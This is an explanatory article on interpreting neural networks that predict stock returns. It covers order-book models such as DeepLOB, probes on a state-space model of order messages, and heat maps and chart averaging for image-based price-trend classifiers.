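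A network could learn many different ways of predicting returns. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) calculated 29,315 accounting ratios for listed companies. For each ratio, they simulated buying the tenth of stocks at one end of the ranking and selling the tenth at the other. They then compared the strategies that were statistically significant in at least a tenth of the 30-year periods they examined. More than 80% of the pairs had a correlation between -0.25 and 0.25, so these were largely separate ways of predicting returns. This doesn't show that networks switch between them. Training the same network from several random starting points and comparing the features would test that directly.

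In the second network, 0.6u − 0.8w equals m exactly, so a researcher who is already looking for momentum can recover it despite the rotation. But one who inspects u and w separately, with no particular concept in mind, may never find it.

### When the market changes

Cho points out that the data for a task like digit recognition hardly changes over decades. In markets, she says, a financial crisis seems to occur roughly every year, and afterwards the data may follow a different distribution. Jane Street's recruiting page *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* adds that the firm's own trades influence the data it tries to model.

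Whether a change in market regime makes a unit's name obsolete depends on what the name refers to. A unit's weights are fixed after training, so a unit that computes the price change over two days will do so in any regime. But its relation to future returns can disappear, and a looser name can become inaccurate. Suppose a unit becomes active when daily volatility exceeds 2%. A researcher who studies it on data from calm years might call it a crisis detector. In a turbulent year it would be active on most days, and only the name "volatility above 2%" would still be correct. If the firm retrains the network on newer data, the weights change and someone has to check every name again.

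Sirignano and Cont found that the relation between the order book and the next price move was much more stable than this argument suggests. They trained their network on data from January 2014 to May 2015 and tested it on about 500 stocks that were not in the training data. Without any retraining, it was about as accurate in early 2017 as in the summer of 2015. In a comparison on 50 stocks, networks trained on the latest 19 months were on average 7.2% more accurate than those trained on only the latest month. They note that the inputs can change over time while their relation to the next price move stays the same.

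This is good evidence that some of what a network learns from market data lasts. But the network predicted moves only a few seconds ahead on one exchange, and the test period had no crisis like those of 2008 or 2020. Features that predict daily or monthly returns may not be as durable.

### Patterns that people trade away

If traders know that a pattern precedes a price rise, they will buy before the rise. Their buying pushes the price up early, which weakens the pattern. Cho and Ron Minsky, the podcast's host, call this the anti-inductive property of markets. It suggests that the patterns left for a network to find will mostly be ones nobody has named.

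In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 named predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies, including momentum and company size. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks it ranked highest and selling the fifth it ranked lowest.

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% |
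| After the sample but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, the decline is 26% before publication and 58% after it. Some of the original results must have been luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that luck can explain, since some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who acted on the research. In support, they found that trading volume rose in the affected stocks after publication, and that returns stayed higher where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade.

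Publication weakened the patterns but did not eliminate them. The predictors most relevant to sequence models use only market data, such as prices and trading volume. Their returns fell the most, although the difference between their decline and that of other kinds of predictor was not statistically significant.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much a predictor's risk-adjusted performance falls. Either increased investment in newly published strategies or more overfitting in later research could explain this result.

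Chen and colleagues provide a better test of whether names matter. They matched about 200 published predictors to ratios that nobody had proposed but that a simple search had found statistically significant over the same period. After that period, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the matched ratios kept 51%, so patterns without an academic explanation faded about as much as patterns with one.

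When Chen and colleagues applied the automatic search to data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest results all fitted themes that people could understand, such as investment, share issuance and inventory growth. Academics published most of these themes only years or decades later. Naming these patterns was easier than naming a hidden unit, because a ratio of inventory to sales has a description before anyone tests it, and the researchers assigned the themes by hand with the later literature available to them.

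### What trading firms report

People who build these models often can't explain them. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from 2017 to 2020, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. A developer of trading models at a large British hedge fund described one that had performed well in ten years of backtests (simulated trades on past data). He called it the best they had ever done, but senior management refused to use it because nobody could say where its predictions came from.

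Twelve of the 45 raised concerns about overfitting. If nobody knows what pattern a model relies on, it is harder to tell whether the pattern is real. *The Virtue of Simplicity* (2020), another interview study, found that developers limit the complexity of their models to keep them interpretable.

In one of Hansen and Borch's cases, a bank used a neural network to flag unusual trading by its clients. The network's output didn't show why the trading was unusual, but staff could phone the client and ask whether the strategy had changed or an algorithm had broken.

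These interviews are good evidence that unexplained models cause difficulties for firms, but weak evidence that the features inside the models have no meaning. A developer may be unable to explain a network simply because nobody has examined its units. The interviews also took place before sparse autoencoders became common, and because the informants are anonymous, outsiders can't inspect their models.

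Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied a firm that tried to explain its deep network's predictions. They describe the work as a kind of companionship between people and a machine, in which people apply human terms to the machine and machine terms to themselves. This shows how one firm arrived at explanations it could use, but checking whether those explanations matched the network's calculations would require tests such as ablation. Borch, in *Trading Beyond Understanding*, draws on more than a decade of fieldwork and describes trading systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers. The length of the fieldwork makes it unlikely that only a few firms have this problem, but such fieldwork can't determine what a given unit represents.

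More recent interviews suggest that explanation tools have helped only in part. For *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) spoke to 22 people in finance, several of whom said they had dealt with the problem successfully. Others described explanations that named a factor but not its effect. For example, a tool might report that "length of employment" influenced a loan refusal without indicating whether it was too long or too short. Someone with access to the model could find out by changing that number and running the model again, but it would be much harder to find out why the model had learned the relationship.

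Jane Street's account explains why a firm would want more than a list of factors. Cho says the firm's traders and researchers want models to make sense, which gets harder as the models grow. Someone who understands a simple model can adjust its coefficients by hand when an event like the pandemic happens, but for large networks the firm has to rely on strict tests with held-out data. Cho describes the practical obstacles but reports no experiment on the inside of a network, so the account doesn't establish how many of a network's features a person could name.

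### The vocabulary that finance already has

Finance has names for many of the things a network might learn. Momentum means that recent winners tend to keep rising, and reversal means that a recent move tends to be partly undone. Order-flow imbalance is the difference between buying and selling pressure in the orders that reach the market. Perhaps the features of market models do have names, and researchers have missed them because their models were weak or their tests were poor.

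Weak models are part of the explanation. The networks in Saidd's benchmark predicted direction no better than chance, so they may have had few features related to direction to name. Poor tests also contribute. The Monosemanticity Score failed on the bird photographs, so a researcher who applied it to market data could wrongly conclude that a feature has a single meaning, or that it doesn't.

Familiar concepts do appear where the model is strong. Sirignano and Cont examined how their network's forecast depended on the number of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. The network's predicted probability of a fall in price rose with the number of shares for sale at the best ask. When the two sides were balanced, the probability was about the same whether both were large or both were small. Orders further from the best prices had a smaller but still noticeable effect. Mathematical models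 of order queues had predicted this kind of relation, though only under assumptions that might not hold in real markets. Researchers have also found a reversal pattern in a network that takes price charts as input.

These results describe how a forecast responds to the input, but not whether any single unit represents the imbalance between buyers and sellers. As the rotation example shows, very different units can produce the same forecast. False matches are also easy to find when there are many candidate names for a unit. Volatility is related to so many other quantities that a unit can correlate with volatility while computing something else.

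Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, gives an unusually complete example of a name that holds up under testing. He studied a popular method that turns a few stock market predictors into thousands of random nonlinear features, then fits a forecast to as little as 12 months of returns. The method had performed surprisingly well on historical data, which seemed to show that it could extract complex signals from very little information.

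Nagel showed that with so many more features than months, the forecast becomes a weighted average of the 12 past returns. Each month's weight depends on how similar its predictors are to the current ones. Over such a short period, the most similar months are usually the most recent, so recent returns get the most weight and the method follows momentum. Similarity also falls when the predictors are volatile, so the forecast responds to volatility too. The thousands of features amount to what Nagel calls a volatility-timed momentum strategy.

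He then applied the method to artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. It produced the same momentum strategy, which now performed poorly. The name "momentum" was therefore correct, but it described behaviour built into the method, not something learned from the market. The name also applied only to the forecast as a whole. The individual features were random, and a researcher could have examined each one separately without noticing the momentum.

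## Reading filters and building inputs for order-book networks

Order-book networks are a good place to try the methods that worked on images, because they predict better than most networks for daily returns and traders already have names for much of what an order book contains. The best one to start with is DeepLOB, by Zhang and colleagues, because its design fixes which numbers each layer can combine. On London data, it predicted whether the mid-price would rise, fall or stay stationary with 70% accuracy at the shortest horizon, compared with about 33% for guessing.

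### What each layer of DeepLOB combines

The 40 columns of DeepLOB's input are grouped by price level, with four columns per level: ask price, ask volume, bid price and bid volume. Three blocks of convolutional layers combine these columns in stages. Zhang and colleagues start each block with a layer that combines columns, followed by two layers that each combine four successive snapshots. Every layer has 16 filters.

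| Part of the network | What it combines | Inputs that can affect one unit |
|---|---|---|
| First block | The price and volume on one side of one level | 7 snapshots × 2 columns = 14 |
| Second block | The ask and bid sides of one level | 13 snapshots × 4 columns = 52 |
| Third block | All ten levels | 19 snapshots × 40 columns = 760 |
| Inception module | Short stretches of time, of different lengths | Up to 23 snapshots × 40 columns = 920 |
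| LSTM | The whole window | 100 snapshots × 40 columns = 4,000 |

The inception module comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found curve detectors. It applies filters in parallel, some covering three snapshots and others five, along with an operation that keeps the largest of three neighbouring values. Zhang and colleagues compare this to traders' moving averages of different lengths, except that training sets the weights. The LSTM then processes the results in order, and a final layer turns the LSTM's state into three probabilities.

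The first layer's filters move two columns at a time. If they moved one column at a time, the same two weights would apply to a price and its volume, then to that volume and the next price, a problem image filters don't have.

### Comparing the filters with the micro-price

Traders often adjust the mid-price for the number of shares waiting on each side. The result is the micro-price:

micro-price = I × ask price + (1 − I) × bid price

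I = bid volume / (bid volume + ask volume)

Suppose the best bid is 99.99 for 300 shares and the best ask is 100.01 for 100 shares. Then I = 300/400 = 0.75, and the micro-price is 0.75 × 100.01 + 0.25 × 99.99 = 100.005. This is higher than the mid-price of 100.00 because more shares are waiting on the bid side, which makes a rise more likely.

Zhang and colleagues write that the first two of the three layers that combine columns form a micro-price at every level of the book. This is plausible because the second of these layers combines exactly the four numbers in the micro-price formula. However, they infer this from the design and don't show any trained weights.

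A filter also computes a weighted sum, whereas the micro-price multiplies prices by a ratio of volumes. A network that adds 0.000025 to the mid-price for every share by which the bid volume exceeds the ask volume would match the micro-price in the example above, but not if both volumes doubled or halved.

| Bid volume | Ask volume | Micro-price | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100.005 | 100.005 |
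| 600 | 200 | 100.005 | 100.010 |
| 150 | 50 | 100.005 | 100.0025 |

The nonlinear steps between DeepLOB's layers allow a closer approximation, but the trained network may compute something else. A researcher could test this by creating artificial order books with the same ratio of volumes but different totals, much as others drew curves to test InceptionV1. A unit that computes the micro-price should give nearly the same activation for all of them. The researcher would have to account for input scaling, because DeepLOB receives each number relative to its average over the previous five days.

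Other input formats make the first filters easier to read. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (Lucchese, Pakkanen and Veraart, 2022) compares several formats using DeepLOB's architecture. One replaces prices and volumes with order flows, which measure how the waiting volume on each side changes. If the volume at the best bid rises from 300 to 400 shares, the bid flow is +100. If the volume at the best ask falls from 100 to 60, the ask flow is −40. The order-flow imbalance is the difference, 100 − (−40) = 140. A filter with a weight of +1 for the bid flow and −1 for the ask flow computes this imbalance exactly, so a reader can identify the filter from those two weights.

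Lucchese and colleagues also point out that when the book is organized by level, a small order can shift the levels behind it. Suppose the best ask is 100.01, the next is 100.03, and someone offers a single share at 100.02. That share becomes the second ask level and pushes all the deeper asks back by one, which can change 18 of the 40 columns. A unit labeled "large volume at the third ask level" would then be measuring different orders.

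In one comparison, the level format, which was harder to interpret than order flow, also gave worse forecasts. Lucchese and colleagues tested networks on ten Nasdaq stocks at nine horizons and looked at the cases where at least one network clearly beat a benchmark that ignored the order book. DeepLOB with its original ten-level input was among the best models in 11% of these cases, compared with 89% for the order-flow version.

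Weights quickly become harder to interpret in deeper layers. A filter in DeepLOB's first layer has two weights, plus a constant. A filter in the next layer has 64, because it covers four snapshots of 16 channels. By the end of the third block, 760 inputs can affect a unit. As with curve detectors, a researcher would have to work out what the earlier units measure before the later weights meant much, which is slow work. The LSTM has no fixed filter over time, because its gates make the influence of one snapshot depend on the others.

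### Which parts of the book affect a prediction

To examine the network as a whole, Zhang and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each region of one input contributes to the prediction. LIME alters random combinations of regions, runs the network on each altered input and fits a simple model to the results. Suppose a network gives a 70% probability of a price rise, which falls to 50% when LIME alters region A, to 65% when it alters region B, and to 45% when it alters both. A linear model then assigns 20 percentage points to A and 5 to B. These scores describe the network's behavior only for inputs close to this one.

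The published example compares DeepLOB with CNN-I, an earlier convolutional network, on a single window of order-book data. Most of the window had little influence on CNN-I's prediction, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in many other windows. They attribute it to CNN-I's large first filters and its two pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values.

This is useful for comparing the two designs, but it explains little about DeepLOB's features. A high score for the best bid and ask doesn't show whether the network compares their volumes, measures the spread or does something else with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the patterns as sensible, though arguably unusual. They judged plausibility but didn't check whether a network with random weights would produce similar maps.

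### Building a sequence that excites a unit

Activation maximization, which adjusts an input until it strongly excites a unit, can run on any sequence network that has gradients. For a single linear filter it adds nothing to reading the weights. Doubling the input doubles the activation, so the researcher has to fix the input's size, for example by requiring its squared values to add up to 1. The best input x then has the same shape as the filter w:

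x = w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the toy filter with weights −1, 0 and +1, this gives x = (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and an activation of about 1.41. The input (0, 0, 1) has the same size but an activation of only 1.

Deeper units need a regularizer, as they do in image networks. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) applied the method to a network trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with much the same constraints as those used for images.

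Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, adapted the method to single time series. Their program usually starts from a real series instead of noise and aims for a chosen score S*, such as two or three times the average, because the highest possible score tends to come from unnatural inputs. It changes the series x to minimize:

(S(x) − S*)² / S*² + λ₁ Σ|xₜ|^α + λ₂ Σ|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|^β + λ₃ × (average of |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|)

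The first term moves the score S(x) towards the target. The second penalizes extreme values, and the last two penalize jumps. The program also blurs the series and keeps it within set limits. Schlegel and colleagues tested this on data for predicting when machines need maintenance, and maximized the scores of output classes rather than hidden units.

Smoothness is a poor regularizer for market returns because they often change sign and long runs of equal returns almost never occur. The squared differences between consecutive returns add up to 12 for daily returns of +1%, −1%, +1% and −1%, but to 0 for four returns of +1%. A strong smoothness penalty would therefore produce steady trends for many different units, and an analyst might conclude that they all detect momentum.

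Order books have strict rules as well. The best bid has to be below the best ask, prices have to be whole numbers of ticks, and volumes can't be negative. A gradient step can break all of these rules. A program could correct each snapshot, but each snapshot also has to follow from the previous one through orders, trades and cancellations.

Lucchese and colleagues criticize the level format partly because it is hard to define which changes to it are valid. They propose listing the number of shares at each fixed distance from the mid-price. All the inputs then have the same unit, and the book resembles a row of greyscale pixels. Activation maximization would probably be easier on this format, though it could still produce a book that never occurs in practice.

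Researchers could impose a stronger constraint by optimizing a list of orders and running it through a simulated exchange, which would guarantee a valid book. Making the orders realistic would also require a model that generates them, and, as with image generators, it would then be unclear whether a detail came from the unit or the generator. People can usually recognize a distorted picture of a dog, but researchers have no comparable standard for a realistic sequence of orders.

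### Collecting real windows

Searching real data for the inputs that most excite a unit avoids this problem. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review, describes studies that did this for medical measurements and looked at units that respond to GPS driving records. It doesn't include a market example.

The method would be easy to apply to DeepLOB. Each stock in the London data has about 150,000 order-book updates a day, which gives about as many windows. But neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 snapshots, so a researcher would need to space out the top hundred windows, which could otherwise all come from the same few seconds of trading.

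The next step would be to calculate known quantities for each window, such as the spread, the volatility and the order-flow imbalance. Including windows that excite the unit only moderately would help avoid mislabelling it, as happened with the "clock detector" that responded to curves. If the strongest windows all have a high imbalance but many moderate ones don't, "imbalance" describes at best part of the unit's function.

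### Searching for inputs that lose money

*Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) used a similar search to test a trading system. For each of eight US stocks, a recurrent network forecast the distribution of the day's return from past returns and 13 measures of Twitter activity, such as the share of positive posts. The simplest strategy bought the stock in the morning if the mean forecast return was positive and sold it at the close.

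The search picks a property of the forecast, such as its mean, and calculates how sensitive it is to each Twitter measure on each past day. It then changes the most influential measure by a small amount and repeats the process. It leaves the prices unchanged and, to keep the inputs plausible, skips any change that would take a measure outside its historical range.

For the cable company Charter Communications, raising the forecast mean increased the share of days with a trade from 40.0% to 74.7%. The average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17% because the extra trades usually lost money. With a stricter threshold for buying, the share rose from 7.4% to 26.3% and the average return fell from 0.73% to 0.27%.

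The results for other stocks were mixed. Pushing the forecast mean up or down turned a 4.3% gain on the car-parts maker BorgWarner into a loss of more than 4%. The same changes reduced the loss on the software company Autodesk from 11.3% to between 8% and 9%. A less accurate forecast can improve the result if it happens to prevent a bad trade.

The study shows that small changes in the inputs can greatly alter what a trading system does. It also gives some information about the forecasts, since raising their standard deviation mainly changed the measures of positive sentiment. But the search targets the network's output, so it can't show what any hidden unit represents.

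Its plausibility test is also fairly weak because it checks each measure separately. If 80% of posts were positive on one past day and 70% were negative on another, the test would allow both values on the same day, although they add up to more than 100%.

### Equal accuracy from a different design

DeepLOB's layout suggests names for its features, such as a micro-price at each level. *Deep Learning Modelling of the Limit Order Book* (Briola, Turiel and Aste, 2020) found that networks don't need this layout to predict well. If they did need it, that would be some evidence that they use such features.

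They trained several models on about four months of order-book data for Intel and tested them on the following month. Each model received the latest ten snapshots and predicted whether the return would fall in the lowest quarter, the middle half or the highest quarter of past returns. The CNN-LSTM followed DeepLOB's design. The multilayer perceptron received the same 400 numbers as one list, without being told which belonged to the same level or snapshot. The table gives the average accuracy over the three classes. Guessing would score 33%.

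| Horizon in price changes | Multilayer perceptron | CNN-LSTM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 57% | 46% |
| 50 | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 100 | 61% | 55% | 53% |

In a statistical test, the perceptron and the CNN-LSTM performed equivalently at all three horizons on a measure of the correlation between predictions and outcomes. The comparison covers only Intel, whose tick is large relative to its price, and such stocks tend to be easier to predict. DeepLOB was also designed for inputs of 100 snapshots, so using ten gives its filters over time much less data.

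Even so, the result weakens any argument that infers a network's features from its layout. Each of the 512 units in the perceptron's first layer has 400 weights, one for every input. The perceptron's accuracy doesn't show whether it learned something like the micro-price and spread it over many units, or predicts in a different way.

### Features that work on every stock

Sirignano and Cont's LSTM learned features that they call universal. They trained one version on 464 stocks and tested it on 25 others. On each of the 25, it was more accurate than a network trained on that stock alone, by an average of 1.45 percentage points. It was only 0.15 points less accurate than a network trained on all 489 stocks. DeepLOB also lost little accuracy on new stocks, scoring 68.6% on five stocks outside its training data and 70.2% on the five it was trained on.

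This is strong evidence that order books behave similarly across stocks. But these tests measure how well the output predicts prices, and "features" in this sense needn't correspond to units or directions that a person could name. The two rotated networks from the previous section would make the same forecasts for every stock, even though only one has a unit for momentum.

A network could also use different units for different stocks. For example, one group of units might be active when the spread is a single tick and another when it is wider. The network would forecast a new stock of either type accurately, even though the two types shared no features. To test for this, a researcher would have to compare activations across stocks and ablate the same units on each.

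Sirignano and Cont found that scaling each stock's data by its average volume or volatility did not improve the forecasts, and they suggest that the network had learned its own way of scaling the inputs. If so, some units or directions should track a stock's typical volume. This remains a hypothesis because their published analysis of the network covers only how its forecasts respond to the volumes in the book.

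Universality may also be weaker over longer horizons. Lucchese and colleagues trained models on five stocks together and tested them on those five and five others. At least one model beat the benchmark up to 100 order-book events ahead for American Airlines, which was not in the training data. None clearly beat it at any horizon for Charter, one of the five training stocks, although models trained on Charter alone had succeeded up to 50 events ahead.

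### Inside a model of order messages

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model for Limit Order Books*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) looked directly for a shared feature. They trained a Mamba-3 state-space model on four years of messages for eight large US stocks. Each message reports a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The model learned to predict the next message without receiving the order book itself.

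They then trained linear probes to read known quantities from the model's internal state. On a month of Google data that the model had not seen, a probe explained 59% of the variation in order-flow imbalance over the last 500 messages. The same procedure explained only 1% for a copy of the model with random weights, and 12% when it used a snapshot of the order book instead of the model's state. The model had therefore learned to track order flow and was not simply reading it from the latest book.

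State-space models also allow something close to reading a filter. The state is exactly a weighted sum of contributions from past messages, and Mohl and colleagues calculated the weights. In the layer where the probe worked best, the latest message contributed 7% of the order-flow signal, and the last 56 messages contributed half. In four of the layer's eight parts, a message's contribution took 28 to 66 messages to halve. In the same layer of the random model, it took at most ten messages in every part, so training had created the longer memory. The weights change with the input, unlike those of a convolutional filter, so the researchers had to recalculate them for every window.

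The results on other stocks depended on how the researchers handled extreme values. For Meta and Microsoft, the probes explained almost none of the variation in order-flow imbalance, because a few extreme bursts accounted for much of it. After the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, the probes explained at least 40% of the variation on all ten stocks tested, including two that the model had never seen. This is much better evidence of a shared feature than forecast accuracy alone, though probes can read a quantity on every stock even if the model doesn't always represent it in the same direction.

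Mohl and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They calculated the difference between its average state after heavy buying and after heavy selling, then added multiples of that difference to the state. The predicted probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 42% with the strongest push toward selling to 61% with the strongest push toward buying. Differences calculated from shuffled labels did not have this effect. When the model then generated 50 messages, pushes toward selling shifted the order flow as expected, but the price stayed within the range that the shuffled-label differences produced.

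The probes could find only quantities the researchers had thought to look for. The state also contained little information about future prices. When the mid-price moved over the next 25 messages, a linear model using the state predicted the direction correctly 61.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a similar model using the order book directly.

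## Heat maps for networks that read price charts as images

Some researchers draw market data as a chart and train an image classifier on the picture. The network and the methods for inspecting it both come from computer vision, so researchers don't have to adapt either one to sequences. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, trained convolutional networks on charts of US stocks. They wanted to have the networks find predictive patterns, not to test patterns that people had already named.

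### Drawing a price history as pixels

Each day takes up three columns of pixels. One pixel in the left column marks the opening price, a vertical line in the middle column runs from the day's low to its high, and one pixel in the right column marks the closing price. A moving average of the price crosses the chart, and bars along the bottom show the trading volume. All of this is white on a black background. The charts cover 5, 20 or 60 days, so they are 15, 60 or 180 pixels wide.

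Each chart is scaled so that its lowest price sits at the bottom of the price area and its highest at the top. A stock that moved by 1% over the week can therefore produce the same picture as one that moved by 20%. The image shows the shape of the price path but not the size of the moves, so the network has no direct way to learn a feature like "daily volatility above 2%". Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found that this scaling was a key source of the networks' predictive power.

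Position in a chart also has a fixed meaning. The right edge is always the latest day, whereas a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. In *Predicting Stock Market Trends Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a replication of the study, Özkul (2026) points out that this is awkward for convolutional networks. Their filters detect the same shape anywhere, and their pooling layers discard some information about where it was. This does little harm in recognizing a face, but a price crossing its moving average on the first day of a chart means something different from one crossing it on the last.

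Jiang and colleagues trained nine networks, three for each chart length, to predict whether a stock's return would be positive over the next week, month or quarter. The training data ran from 1993 to around 2000, and the test data ran from then to 2019. According to the course slides *Introduction to "(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends"*, they used a random 70% of the early charts for training and the other 30% for validation.

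These networks predict returns. Dixon and Zeng (*How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?*, 2024) rebuilt them and sorted stocks each week by the predicted probability of a rise. Buying the top tenth and selling the bottom tenth earned 80% a year from 2001 to 2019, with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of 7.18. Nobody could have earned this in practice, and giving larger companies more weight cut the return to 23%. But the networks had clearly learned something, unlike those in Saidd's benchmark.

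It was not obvious what the networks had learned. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the regressions that Jiang and colleagues ran on the networks' forecasts. Standard measures of past price movements, risk and liquidity together explained only about 10% of the variation in forecasts across stocks. A logistic model built from the price and volume data behind the charts explained less than half of the variation. That model gave a hint of what the networks had learned by linking higher future returns to stocks that closed near the bottom of their recent range after an increase in volume.

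### How Grad-CAM works

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, marks the regions of an image that raised a network's score for a particular class. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it for photographs in 2017. *Interpretable image-based deep learning for price trend prediction in ETF markets* (Zhang, Zhao and Lin, 2023) sets out the calculation for a chart.

The method uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel k produces a coarse grid of activations, Fᵏ. Let u be the network's score for "up" before it converts its scores to probabilities. The first step calculates how fast u would rise if each activation in the grid increased, then averages these gradients over the channel's Z cells:

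wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂u / ∂Fᵏᵢⱼ

The weight wₖ is positive if the channel tends to raise the score. The second step adds up the grids, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative results to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Fᵏ)

A program then enlarges L to the size of the chart and colours it. Suppose a layer has two channels and three cells, one for each third of the chart. If the gradients for channel A are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its weight is 0.4. If those for channel B are −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, its weight is −0.3.

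| | Early days | Middle days | Late days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Activation of B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 × A − 0.3 × B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Heat map for "up" | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The map highlights the late days. It leaves out the early days because they counted against "up", though they could appear in a separate map for "down".

On charts, averaging the gradients can remove a channel from the map even though the prediction depends on it. Suppose channel A detects a close near the day's low, which raises the score if it comes on the last day but lowers it if it comes on the first. With gradients of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, the channel's weight would be zero. This can happen in networks like those of Jiang and colleagues, because the final layer has separate weights for each position.

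The grid is also coarse. If a network has four pooling layers that each halve the width, a 30-day chart 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 14 cells wide, and each cell covers about two days. Even a perfectly faithful map of this kind couldn't separate the last day from the one before, or show whether the network responded to the closing price, the length of the bar or the volume.

### Averaging the charts the network ranks highest

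Dixon and Zeng took a simpler approach. They collected the charts that the network ranked in the top or bottom tenth and averaged them pixel by pixel. With n charts of equal weight, the value at row i and column j is:

Hᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ aᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾

Here a is 1 if the pixel is white in chart k and 0 if it is black. If 900 of 1,000 charts have their last closing price in the bottom row, the pixel at that position gets the value 0.9. Averaging works on charts because a given pixel always stands for the same day and the same position in the price range. Photographs of dogs would average to a grey blur because the dogs are in different places.

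Because some patterns may be common to all charts, Dixon and Zeng also averaged every 5-day chart from 2001 to 2019 for comparison, and found mostly flat or noisy trends. In the charts that the network ranked highest, by contrast, prices fell and volume rose over the five days, both more steeply towards the end, and the last closing price was almost always at the very bottom of the chart. The lowest-ranked charts showed roughly the reverse, with a last close at the very top, though their other trends were less steep. The extreme last close was the only pattern that appeared under every weighting of the charts and for every period the network predicted.

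They then turned the picture into numbers. Three of their measures compare the last day with the average of the previous four, after dividing prices and volumes by their highest values in the five-day window. Suppose a stock's highest price in the week is 100 and it closes at 98, 99, 98, 97 and 92. The first four scaled closes average 0.98, so the first measure, the relative last close, is 0.92 − 0.98 = −0.06. The second measure uses the gap between the close and the day's low. If the stock closed 2 above the low on each of the first four days and at the low on the last, this measure is 0 − 0.02 = −0.02. The third uses volume. If scaled volume averaged 0.55 over the first four days and reached 1 on the last, this measure is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The fourth measure is the ordinary return over the five days.

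| Measure | Variation in weekly predictions explained |
|---|---|
| Last close compared with earlier closes | 16% |
| Last gap between close and low compared with earlier gaps | 15% |
| Return over the five days | 8% |
| Last volume compared with earlier volume | 6% |
| All four together | 31% |

The four measures explained 24% of the variation in monthly predictions. Nine more measures of the level, slope and curvature of prices and volume added almost nothing to the weekly result.

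Dixon and Zeng also built a trading strategy from each measure and compared the four with the network's strategy. Together they explained 73% of the variation in its weekly returns and 48% in its monthly returns. (The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 71% for weekly returns and 29% for monthly predictions.) The 31% is a better guide than the 73% to how well the measures describe the network, because each strategy holds many stocks and differences between individual stocks largely cancel out. Two strategies can rise and fall together because both profit from the same market effect, even if they choose different stocks.

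### The part the four measures miss

Some of the remaining 69% may come from combinations of the same measures, because the regression can only add them up. If the network treats a low close as a good sign only when volume is high, the regression will miss part of that rule. Dixon and Zeng found another part by looking at exceptions to a simple bet on reversals, which would favour stocks that had fallen. In the network's top tenth, 24% of the stocks had risen over the previous five days.

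They separated stocks that had risen from stocks that had fallen and sorted each group by the network's predictions. A reversal strategy, which bought the highest-ranked fallers and sold the lowest-ranked risers, earned 105% a year. A trend-following strategy, which bought the highest-ranked risers and sold the lowest-ranked fallers, earned 42%. The correlation between the two strategies was only 20%. The trend-following return seems to come from small companies, since it disappeared when larger ones got more weight.

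The average charts for continuing trends also differed, showing a steady rise or fall that slowed or slightly reversed on the last day, without the extreme close. The first set of averages had blended these charts with the more numerous reversals. Averaging everything that activates a polysemantic unit in an image classifier, such as the one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, could lead to a similar mistake.

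Averaging also describes the stocks a network chooses, not its units, so two networks with different features but the same rankings would produce identical averages. The averages can include patterns the network doesn't use. A stock that closes at its low for the week has usually been falling, and sharp falls often come with heavy trading. Falling prices and rising volume would then appear in the average chart even if the network responded only to the last close. Dixon and Zeng acknowledge this limit. They contrast their method with Grad-CAM and say theirs shows the patterns an investor can see in the resulting portfolios.

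### Testing whether the last days matter

The claim that a network relies mainly on recent days is easy to believe because most analysts would expect it before seeing any heat map, so it needs to be tested on the network itself. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this for 20-day charts. They trained a convolutional network using the procedure of Jiang and colleagues, calculated how sensitive its forecast was to each pixel, and averaged the results over 100 random charts. The sensitivity was concentrated in the last one or two days.

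They compared this with a vision transformer, DINOv2, which searches three decades of charts for the 1,000 that most resemble the current one. Its forecast is the average of the returns that followed those charts. Before any training on charts, its forecasts were sensitive to the whole 20-day window. After the researchers retrained it to treat charts followed by similar returns as similar, the sensitivity shifted towards recent days but still covered the whole window. The transformer also responded strongly to the volume bars, to which the convolutional network gave little weight.

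The charts were the same, so their appearance alone does not explain why the recent days stood out. Part of the difference could still come from the measurement, because Chen, Liu and colleagues had to define sensitivity differently for the transformer. They therefore also shuffled the order of the days within parts of the window, and they report that this confirmed the differences between the models.

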